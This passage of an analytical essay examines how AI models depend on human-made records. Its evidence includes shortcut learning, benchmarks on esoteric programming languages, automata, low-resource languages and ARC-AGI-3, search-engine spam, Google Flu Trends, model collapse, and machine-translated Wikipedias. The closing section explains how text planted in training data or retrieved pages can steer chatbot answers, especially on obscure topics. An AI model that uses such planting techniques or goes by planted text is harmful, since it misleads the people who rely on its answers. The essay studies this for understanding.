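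In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat this as one example of a general problem. A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer in training but is not what the designers wanted the system to learn. Background can be a shortcut as well as texture. If most photographs of cows show grass, a system can learn to identify cows by the grass, and may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues note related problems in animal psychology and in education, where a student may pass an exam by memorising answers.

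A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) therefore measured separately how much information about shape a network held and how much that information affected its answers. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) describes training on repainted pictures, whose texture no longer indicates the answer, as one remedy. This makes shape more useful to the network, although it already received the shapes as pixels.

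Pixels are therefore not enough to prevent such failures. However, these classifiers have only part of an independent channel. Their input comes from the animals, but the feedback on their answers comes from labels that people wrote, much as the captioning model's came from captions. The classifiers never have to act on their answers, so they get no feedback from trying to treat grass as a cow.

Rarity does not fully explain this case either. Cats with elephant skin are about equally rare for people and classifiers, yet people go by shape. The cues a learner has come to rely on also matter, and these depend on which mistakes its training has penalized.

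### Whether any evidence is direct

A serious objection to the contrast between records and independent channels is that both rely on inference. PageRank infers a page's usefulness from links, but any other search engine would also have to infer it from something, because even a perfect intelligence couldn't observe usefulness directly. The nurse likewise infers the presence of venom from swelling.

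People who read through PageRank's results are still inferring quality from what they read. They mostly agree on which results are bad, so a defender of the contrast could reply that their judgement must be closer to the real quality than a count of links is. This shows that some evidence is better than other evidence, so to stop using a proxy can only mean using more and different evidence and drawing better conclusions from it.

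The objection refutes the idea that only grounded systems have direct access to things. Grounded systems and others still differ in degree, by the number of separate causal routes from the thing to the system. A thousand first-aid pages copied from one old manual count as a single route, because an error in the manual would appear on all of them. A nurse who has read the manual and also treats patients has two routes.

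Suppose someone consults n pages about an antivenom. Each author makes an independent mistake with probability p. With probability q, all the pages are wrong together, perhaps because they all predate the arrival of the new viper. The chance that every page is wrong is:

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.05, the chance is 24% with one page and 5.8% with three. A fourth page lowers it only to 5.2%, and no number of further pages can bring it below 5%. If the person adds to the three pages a crude blood test that is also wrong a fifth of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the age of the pages, the chance that all four sources are wrong falls to 0.2 × 5.8%, or about 1.2%. A poor source can therefore help more than any number of extra pages if it fails for different reasons.

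Information about snakebites reaches a large collection of text by many routes, because toxicologists, patients and journalists learn about them in different ways. A model can detect disagreements between these sources. But every route depends on somebody writing something down before the model's training ended. The difference between the model and the nurse may hardly matter when that last step works, but it becomes large in the three cases where it fails.

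### A comparison that could decide

Outdated records do not separate the two explanations as clearly as the table suggested. A defender of the rarity explanation can say that the snake is common in the training text but the correct new treatment is rare, so the model fails for the same reason that GPT-4 failed to decode shuffled sentences. Showing that a model improves when it gains an independent channel would not decide between the explanations either. A model that can run a program could decode any shift cipher, but the program would be doing a calculation that the model does unreliably rather than supplying missing information about the world.

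A better test would compare matched systems that differ only in whether they have an independent channel. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same hospital notes. One copy would also receive readings from an automatic venom test, each attached to the right patient. The other would receive the same readings shuffled among the patients, so it would have as much extra data but learn nothing from it about any particular bite. The researchers would then test both copies on snakes that appear equally often in the notes, and both would continue to receive readings during testing.

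They would then test both copies on a snake with no records, a change in how hospitals define a bite, and the spread of a viper that the notes do not yet mention. If rarity explains everything, the two copies should do equally badly. If the channel matters, only the copy with the correct readings should detect that something is wrong, and giving the other copy more notes of the old kind should not close the gap.

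A third copy could receive the correct readings in sentences a technician writes the same day. If it did as well as the first, the problem with relying on records would be their gaps and delays, not that people wrote them.

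## Performance where human-made material is scarce

Most published tests of how scarcity affects performance are less controlled than a comparison of two matched hospital systems. Researchers compare a model's score on tasks that people have written little about with its score on familiar ones. How to read the result depends on what else the model receives, which may be a manual, feedback from a running program, a grammar book or nothing.

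### Programming languages that few people use

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short programming problems and asked five leading models to solve each one in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. A program in Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare has the form of a play. Brainfuck has eight commands of one character each, which move along a row of memory cells, change a cell by one, read or print a character, and repeat. This Brainfuck program prints the letter A:

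```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The program sets the first cell to 8, adds 8 to the second cell eight times, adds 1 more to reach 65, the code for "A", and prints that letter. Even adding two numbers is awkward, because a program has to turn the typed digits into values and then turn the result back into digits.

The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. For the esoteric languages, every model received documentation with worked examples. Some versions of the test added three solved problems, and others allowed up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter, the program that runs the code. A solution counted only if it passed all six of a problem's test cases.

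OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best score. It solved nine of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, a language where the commands lie on a grid and the program can run in four directions. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter in any of the five languages, and the three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Rarity cannot explain all of this gap, because the inventors of these languages also made them hard to use. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not produce such a collapse, since AI systems have solved mathematics olympiad problems. But tracking memory cells through hundreds of symbols is hard in a different way from finding a proof. They concede that a causal claim would require testing models trained on varying amounts of an invented language as complex as a common one.

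Their own counts of public code also fit the rarity explanation only loosely. The table shows how many GitHub repositories carry each language's tag and GPT-5.4's best result with any prompting method. The last column comes from a later study in which the model worked as an agent.

| Language | Repositories | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
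| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 repositories by the same count, so all five languages are rare by comparison. Among the five, however, models did not consistently score higher on languages with more repositories. Sharma and Chopra class Befunge-98, like Brainfuck, as less scarce, but Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, on which every model scored zero. The models' attempts at Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which the interpreter rejects.

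The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have caused the models to fail some problems. Sharma and Chopra considered it ample, but in the later study one correct Brainfuck program for adding two integers was 24,500 characters long. Shorter solutions exist, but a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens if its reasoning counts towards the limit.

Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline, so it is also unclear how well people would do. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and the interpreters, which shows that the tasks are possible, but few programmers would get a long Brainfuck program right within five corrections.

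### The same model with a workspace

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent could edit files, run programs without limit and reuse its files from earlier problems. It could submit three solutions per problem, and the only feedback was the number of hidden tests each solution passed.

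GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%. Both studies used GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting, so a newer model does not explain its rise from near zero. The agents also did not have more information about the test cases, since the models in the earlier study's feedback rounds saw the input and expected output of every test and the agents never did.

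Access to an interpreter does not by itself ensure good performance. According to EsoLang-Bench's March 2026 project page, coding agents with interpreters scored at most 13.8% in any language. In the later study, the weakest of three Claude models hardly improved when allowed to run more programs, while Opus 4.6 improved steadily.

The logs show that the strongest agents, unlike the others, often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Python let them name memory cells and reuse pieces of arithmetic once they worked. When the researchers forbade such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. Sharma and colleagues report that results on Whitespace and Shakespeare barely changed.

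Describing the strategy to weaker agents made little difference, but giving them working helper code improved their results. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems unaided, 12 with written advice and 64 with the code, which contained no solutions to the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the code.

The agents succeeded largely by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which supports the rarity explanation because they still relied on the Python code people have written. But even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with five in the prompting study. This weakens the explanation, since being able to try things out made up for some of the missing examples.

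### New languages and a language for physicists

Gleam and MoonBit are new but otherwise ordinary programming languages, so they test the effect of rarity better than languages designed to be awkward. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models on them. The models scored 59% to 89% in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in five less common languages, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

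The models had no manuals in that comparison. A Python programmer who had never seen MoonBit would presumably do no better, since nobody can guess the rules of a language. The more informative result is that showing the models examples or relevant documentation helped less than further training on the small amount of public code. That training raised scores to about 15%. Scores passed 25% when the researchers trained a version without instruction tuning and then added the difference between the parameters of the instruction-tuned and untuned versions. All four models are now old, and none had the tools of a coding agent.

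A result from September 2026 shows that a shortage of examples can be overcome with little computation. Particle physicists use the language Form to handle algebraic expressions with millions of terms. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that general models with up to 756 billion parameters produced no working program on 100 open-ended tasks when given no documentation. He then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 4,633 examples in about 35 minutes on one processor.

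The small model gave exactly the right output on 97.7% of 664 fully specified tasks. The tasks resembled much of its training material, so that figure is weak evidence of how far the skill extends. On open-ended tasks, 83% of its programs ran, but where a task had a single reference answer, only 18.0% gave that answer. The best general model, with part of a manual in its prompt, scored 5.6% on that measure. On smaller and harder sets of tasks, the small model and the general ones performed about equally well. The general models did not include the flagship systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

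People had written only 43 of the training examples. Language models produced nearly all the others, some based on programs in the Form manual and a tutorial. Chargeishvili kept the generated programs that ran and passed further checks. The small model therefore needed examples, but most did not have to come from people. Running a program in Form showed whether it worked, but not always whether it did what the instruction asked, so a second language model checked that too.

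### Automata missing from the textbooks

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. To accept strings of *a*'s and *b*'s whose third symbol from the end is *a*, it has to track whether each of the last three symbols was an *a*, so it needs 2³, or 8, states.

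Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) used such problems in *Beyond Memorization* because a program can check the answers and new problems are practically unlimited. They collected 90 problems from textbooks and websites and built another 180 that they could not find anywhere else. The three models they tested answered every factual question about automata correctly and solved the example above. All three failed on a variant that requires the fourth symbol from the end to be *a* and forbids the sequence *bb* anywhere before an *a*.

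The share of problems solved was:

| Problems | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, asked directly | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New, prompted to try four methods | 24.1% | Frequent timeouts | 54.0% |

Shelat and colleagues say the two example languages call for similar reasoning. However, the second requires a much larger automaton. The smallest correct one has 17 states, including one for strings that have already broken the rule about *bb*. The researchers made most of the new problems by combining more conditions or deriving long expressions from random machines, so these problems are also larger, which weakens the comparison.

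The derivation uses Arden's theorem. In the notation of the field, + means "or", ε is the empty string and * means any number of repetitions, including none. If P does not allow the empty string, then:

R = Q + RP has the solution R = QP*

For instance, a state that the machine starts in and returns to whenever it reads *b* satisfies R = ε + R*b*, which gives R = *b*\*. Repeating this for every state of a random machine produces expressions that are unlikely to match any in a textbook, but they are also long. The researchers rate 74 of the 180 new problems as hard, including the derived expressions whose smallest automaton has at least 13 states. Without familiar problems of the same size, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from novelty.

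The scoring is also strict. The expression *a*\*(*a*+*b*)(*a*+*b*)\**a* describes all strings of at least two symbols that end in *a*. One model took it to mean all strings ending in *a*, which is wrong only about the string "a", but an automaton built on that reading would still be scored as a failure.

When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers gave it up to three hints, stopping once it solved the problem. The first hint gave examples of strings that the model's automaton wrongly accepted or rejected, the second identified which part of its reasoning was at fault, and the third gave the exact error. The models eventually solved all the easy problems. On hard ones, the first hint was enough in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, but 39% to 54% remained unsolved after all three.

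When a model still fails after someone has named its exact error, missing information cannot explain the failure. Shelat and colleagues found that the models often failed to apply conditions they had stated correctly, for instance describing strings that end in *ab* and then building a machine for *ba*. Gemini improved when it had to try four standard methods, which also suggests that it had more relevant information than its first answers showed. Converting an expression into an automaton is a routine calculation for a computer, but none of the models could run a program.

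### Human languages with little text

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials also took the test.

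The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference version:

| Direction | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

This comparison is fairer than most because the person had no access to Kalamang speakers and relied on the same human-made material as the models. Any advantage the person had must have come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the world or practice in learning languages. However, the comparison included only one person, and the models date from 2023.

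A grammar book contains both explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two and found that almost all of the benefit came from the translated sentences. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model trained on the sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

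This resembles the results with the esoteric languages, where models gained a lot from working code but little from written advice about a strategy. Models can still make some use of grammatical explanations. On tasks closer to grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed, Aycock and colleagues got their best results from a short list of the language's grammatical features. For translation, the models seem to have needed example translations.

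Scarcity also affects languages with far more speakers than Kalamang. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) tests practical common sense in more than 100 languages. Researchers from 65 countries wrote the questions by hand, each with two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Leading models did well on average, but their accuracy was up to 37 points lower in some languages with little text.

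Water boils in the same way whatever language people speak, so a model that does well in English must have much of the relevant knowledge. What it lacks in the other language is partly the means to understand the question. Many of the questions also concern local foods and customs, about which people may have written little in any language. Neither problem shows that the model's English words are ungrounded, since a nurse would do badly on questions about snakebite in a language she had hardly studied. (Even the text that exists can overstate the supply, because software wrote parts of some small Wikipedias.)

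### Games without instructions

The programming languages and automata came with written rules, and Kalamang came with a grammar. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, so a low score cannot mean that the games are unsolvable.

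When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best models scored almost nothing. The leading results since then, as ARC Prize reported them, are:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the 62.7%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for models from any company, so that score should be used for comparisons with other models. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as a game goes on.

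The two figures therefore show that much of what GPT-6 Astra still lacked on the standard harness was a better way to keep track of what it had already seen. They don't show progress over time. People playing the games can keep track from memory, without special software, so neither harness is obviously the fair one for comparing the model with people.

The rise from March to September is harder to interpret because the models also changed. Their developers may have trained them on similar games, which would make this kind of task familiar. The developers may also have trained the models more generally to explore and learn from the results of their actions. Scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, even if no model has seen the test games.

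### Rarity, missing grounding or lag

Models keep failing new tests after they learn to pass old ones, and a purely temporary lag would explain only the improvement on the old tests. According to ARC Prize, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of non-interactive puzzles, while a preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Success on one unfamiliar task had carried over very little to the next. Someone who needs help with an undocumented company system today gains little if a model masters a published test six months after its release.

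Rarity in training explains more of the evidence, though not all of it. Examples helped with Form, Gleam, MoonBit and Kalamang, usually more than explanations did. But GPT-5.4 went from failing on Brainfuck to solving almost every problem without any more Brainfuck in its training. How much a lack of examples hurts a model's performance depends on whether the model can experiment and whether it can translate the task into one it can already do.

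A lack of grounding explains little here, because Brainfuck's documentation defines every symbol and an automaton has no connection to the physical world. ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on grounding, because the player has to discover facts that nobody has supplied. The rise to 62.7% suggests that models without human-like perception can, at least sometimes, learn a new environment by acting in it.

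However, none of these tests reproduces the previous section's example of an island viper whose venom has effects that nobody has recorded. An interpreter or a game responds to every attempt within moments, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. A patient's condition changes slowly and for many reasons at once, and a hospital cannot try thousands of treatments to see which ones work. Rapid improvement on programs and games is therefore weak evidence that a system could learn about a new snake as quickly.

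## Performance when human-made material changes or is manipulated

A model that fails at Brainfuck or Kalamang has too little human-made material to learn from. Search engines often have too much, because people produce huge amounts of it just to influence the results.

### Links made for the ranking

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a parent's beak to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that the chicks respond to a few features of the beak, such as thinness, redness and strong contrast. They reacted more strongly to a red stick with painted stripes than to a real gull. These features work as a proxy for a parent in the nest because nobody there benefits from faking them.

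When PageRank was new, people mostly linked to a page because they wanted their readers to see it, so links indicated quality as a by-product. Once Google ranked pages by their links, the owner of a bad page could attract visitors by acquiring links, which was often cheaper than improving the page. This is an example of optimization by proxy, in which a program selects for something easy to measure and people who profit from being selected produce that thing without the quality it used to indicate.

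Bayes' rule shows how much a link's value as evidence can fall:

P(good | well linked) = P(well linked | good) × P(good) / P(well linked)

Suppose 20% of pages are good, and 80% of good pages and 10% of bad pages are well linked. The probability that a well-linked page is good is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 0.67. If owners of bad pages buy links until 60% of those pages are well linked, the probability falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 0.25. A well-linked page is now only slightly more likely to be good than a page chosen at random, even though the good pages and the program haven't changed.

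The share of good pages can fall too. Around 2010, Demand Media paid writers about $5 an article and expected them to research and write five an hour on popular search topics. If pages like these reduced the share of good pages from 20% to 10%, the probability would fall further, from 0.25 to 0.13.

In a *Fortune* column, Weintraub (2011), in *What ever happened to PageRank?*, complained that sites that copied popular articles often ranked above the originals. This puzzled him because "Only spam links to spam", so he expected PageRank to give such sites very low scores. But PageRank's formula gives every page a minimum score of 0.15/N, where N is the number of pages, even if nothing links to it. If a spammer creates 1,000 such pages that each link only to one target, the target's score is:

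0.15/N + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15/N ≈ 128/N

The average score is 1/N, so a thousand worthless pages can give the target about 128 times the average. Spam can therefore gain from links that come only from spam. This doesn't explain the cases Weintraub saw, since by 2011 Google used many signals besides PageRank.

Links can also mislead when the people who make them are honest. In 2010, the owner of an online shop called DecorMyEyes overcharged customers and threatened those who complained. He hoped their angry reviews would raise his ranking because each one added a link to his site, and the shop came to appear above the websites of the designers whose glasses it sold. Anyone who read the reviews would have avoided the shop, but a program that only counts links counts a warning as a recommendation, so customers who relied on the ranking were misled. The scheme ended when police arrested the owner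 after a *New York Times* article about the shop.

### A year of product searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured how well search engines resist manipulation. They ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", about every two weeks for most of a year, ending in September 2023. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a visitor clicks through or buys something. The commission gives the owner a reason to seek a high ranking whether or not anyone has tested the products.

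For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a simple word-matching method to a fixed collection of popular web pages. They obtained Google's results through Startpage, which relays them.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
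| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links, but that figure is a poor baseline because few of those pages were reviews. Google also returned more reviews than ChatNoir did (54% of results against 39%), which could explain a good part of the difference between them. An affiliate link doesn't prove that a review is bad, since some sites that really test products use them. The stronger evidence is that, on average, pages nearer the top of the commercial results had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording.

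Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether the spam sites had benefited from networks of links or from features of the pages themselves, so the study does not show that bought links caused the high rankings. They found that some spammers had probably bought or hijacked the addresses of older, unrelated sites. Any remaining links to the old site would then count in favour of the spam site, so they would be out of date as well as misleading.

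The web has plenty of writing about headphones, so the rarity of the topic cannot explain these results. People were often misled too. Bevendorff and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary German users knew little about how site owners influence rankings, and that less knowledgeable users tended to trust Google more. Bevendorff's team recognised spam by inspecting the sites, but even they often disagreed about whether a site was spam, a low-effort review site or a magazine. Somebody would have had to try the headphones to find out whether a recommendation was right.

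Spam sites often disappeared after Google updated its ranking, but pages with affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the study. Bing started from a worse position and made a larger change, reducing the number of affiliate links on its most heavily commercial results by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Over the same year, the wording of the results became more repetitive on all the search engines.

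A search engine has to rank billions of pages with little computation for each, while a spammer can spend days on one. Combining many signals makes rankings harder to manipulate, but the combination is still a proxy for quality. Google also records what users do with its results, which page owners have less control over. These records can reveal a manipulated ranking after the fact, but spammers can imitate users, and real users who trust a bad review will click on it.

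What counts as manipulation can also be disputed. Bevendorff and colleagues found that the most common newcomers among the frequent sites were magazines with a separate low-quality review section, which can benefit from the reputation of the rest of the magazine. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google defends its anti-spam policy against a European Commission investigation that it calls misguided, and says that a German court has already dismissed a similar claim.

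### Google Flu Trends

People can also make a proxy fail without trying to. Google Flu Trends used how often people searched for 45 terms to estimate the current share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually came out about two weeks late. Google's engineers chose the terms by comparing 50 million candidates with 1,152 past CDC data points and selecting ones that matched well.

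With so many candidates, some terms will match by accident. If only one unrelated term in 100,000 happened to follow the official figures closely, there would be 500 such terms. The engineers noticed and removed some of them, including searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter. The service still partly detected winter instead of flu, and it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

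Google revised the model that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013 they were more than double the official figures. Media coverage of a bad flu season may have contributed, but it cannot explain errors that lasted two years.

Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might then search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it. Searches about treatments and about how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends. This evidence is indirect because Google never published the 45 search terms that Flu Trends used.

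As with the hospital that adopted a new form, people's practices changed but the illness did not. A health official who had only the search counts would probably have overestimated flu too, because the counts did not show what Google had suggested to users. More searches would not have helped, since they would all have passed through the same altered website. The error was discovered because the CDC collected its figures separately.

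The CDC's figures are also human records, but they have different weaknesses from searches. Researchers compared how far each kind of estimate was from the final official figures, on average:

| Estimate | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures, adjusted for season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Official data help because the errors in Flu Trends tended to persist from week to week. If the latest CDC report gives 4% for a week in which Flu Trends had estimated 6%, a current Flu Trends estimate of 7.5% can be reduced by the same proportion, to 5%. The researchers' method was more elaborate, but it also used recent errors to correct the current estimate. The searches did contain useful information, since adding them reduced the error of the CDC-based estimate by about a quarter.

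In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) state that problems like those of Google Flu Trends are not inherent to working with large datasets. Google changed the model again in October 2013, but Lazer and colleagues titled their report on the following season *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

### Models trained on the output of models

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of new web pages may contain text that a model wrote or modified, including pages that people wrote and then edited with a model.

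Model collapse is the gradual loss of information that can occur when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. Suppose that a model trains on 100 reports of snakebite, one of which mentions drooping eyelids. Assume that it learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new reports at random, and that the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new reports mentions drooping eyelids is:

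(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If none of the reports includes the symptom, later models in the chain can't learn it, because it never appears in their training text. After ten generations, the chance that the symptom has disappeared is about 84%. In the chains where it survives, it appears in about 6% of reports on average, which is far too many. Larger samples protect this symptom but not rarer ones. With a million reports, a symptom that appears in only one of them has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

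Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested how language models perform when they are trained on text generated by earlier models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia, used it to write a continuation of every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but it rose again in models trained on generated text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

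Shumailov and colleagues gave their models a prompt about the architecture of medieval church towers, and the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Any reader would notice that, but the earlier stages of decline are harder to spot because a snakebite report can leave out a rare symptom without containing anything false. The researchers could measure the decline because they had kept some human-written text for testing.

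Their use of beam search to generate the continuations may have sped up the loss, because beam search looks for probable text and so tends to leave out unusual wording. The experiment without original data is also an extreme case, since developers can keep the text they already have.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They proved a result for a simple model that fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If c is the first generation's error and n is the number of generations, the expected errors are:

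replacing: c × n
accumulating: c × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations, the first error is 100 times as large as at the start. The second never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value. In generation 10, the newest data make up a tenth of the collection, so their random errors have a tenth of the effect, and squaring this gives a hundredth. The original data make up only 1% of the collection by generation 100, but they keep the error within the limit.

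The team also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, but not when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment does not show directly what happens to human writing. In models that generate pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

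Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem, partly because they use "model collapse" for several different failures, as *Context Collapse* (2026) notes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, so by their definition an error that stops growing at 1.64 times its starting value is not collapse, though a developer might still want to avoid it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data do worse than models trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a deeper dispute, in which some researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse.

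Researchers agree more about the value of real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without any real data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. However, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a mathematical study of simplified networks, predicts that successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a well-structured set of data instead of degrading. This prediction has not yet been extended to the nonlinear networks that language models use.

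To control the share of real data, developers have to know which text people wrote. They can keep text from before chatbots became common, but newer text is harder to classify. *SynthSentry* (2026), an attempt to detect machine-written text in training data, reports mixed results from tests too small to be conclusive. Newer text still matters because older text can help prevent collapse but contains nothing about later changes, such as the arrival of a viper.

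### Wikipedias in small languages

For some languages, machine-written text may already make up much of what is available. Around 2021, Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which has since closed. He started by deleting almost everything, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the articles, many with machine translation.

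Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition for Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, MIT Technology Review estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

Developers train models on Wikipedia, so a model may learn mistakes from a bad translation and repeat them when someone uses it to write more articles. Later models may then learn from those articles. The danger is greater in a language with little other text. If Wikipedia supplies half of the text in a language and half of its articles are bad translations, a quarter of all the text is bad. The same number of bad articles would hardly matter in English. The estimates cover only the articles and don't measure how much worse any model became by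 training on them.

A person learning Inuktitut from its Wikipedia would pick up the same mistakes as a model. The people who posted the translations presumably could not see the mistakes, but fluent speakers can. A speaker's opinion about snakes is just one more human report, whereas facts about how people use Inuktitut words are facts about what speakers say. Asking speakers about those words is therefore an independent channel, even though it involves no camera or robot.

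These languages are vulnerable because they are rare in training text, but adding more articles of the same kind would make the problem worse. The case therefore doesn't fit neatly under either rarity or dependence on records.

### Text planted for chatbots

People can also publish text to change what chatbots say. The text can reach a chatbot through its training data or through pages it reads while answering a question. The second route works much like manipulating a search engine, because the planted page has to appear in the chatbot's search results. It can also work quickly, since nobody has to wait for a new model.

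Shumailov and colleagues compare this kind of manipulation to content farms and troll farms, where people mass-produced material to mislead search engines and social networks. Google responded to content farms by ranking their articles lower, and DuckDuckGo removed them. Language models make this mass production much cheaper. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* reports that machine-written text became about four times as common in top search results between 2023 and 2025. Most of it was probably not written to influence chatbots, but planted pages are harder to pick out when so many legitimate pages are also machine-written.

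Planted text can be effective because repetition of a claim is usually evidence that it is true. Suppose each independent page making a claim doubles the odds that the claim is true. Ten such pages then multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one person wrote all ten, the odds should only double. A model that treats the pages as independent would overestimate the odds by a factor of 512.

Answers about obscure topics are probably the easiest to manipulate. On a common question, such as whether to suck out snake venom, planted pages compete with thousands of others, but ten planted pages may be most of what exists about a little-known company or a village election.

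Journalists can be fooled in a similar way. Once news media began to treat popular topics on Twitter as a sign of public opinion, political campaigns and companies found ways to make their candidates and products look popular there. This suggests a general difficulty for chatbots, because the incentive to influence their answers grows as people rely on them more.

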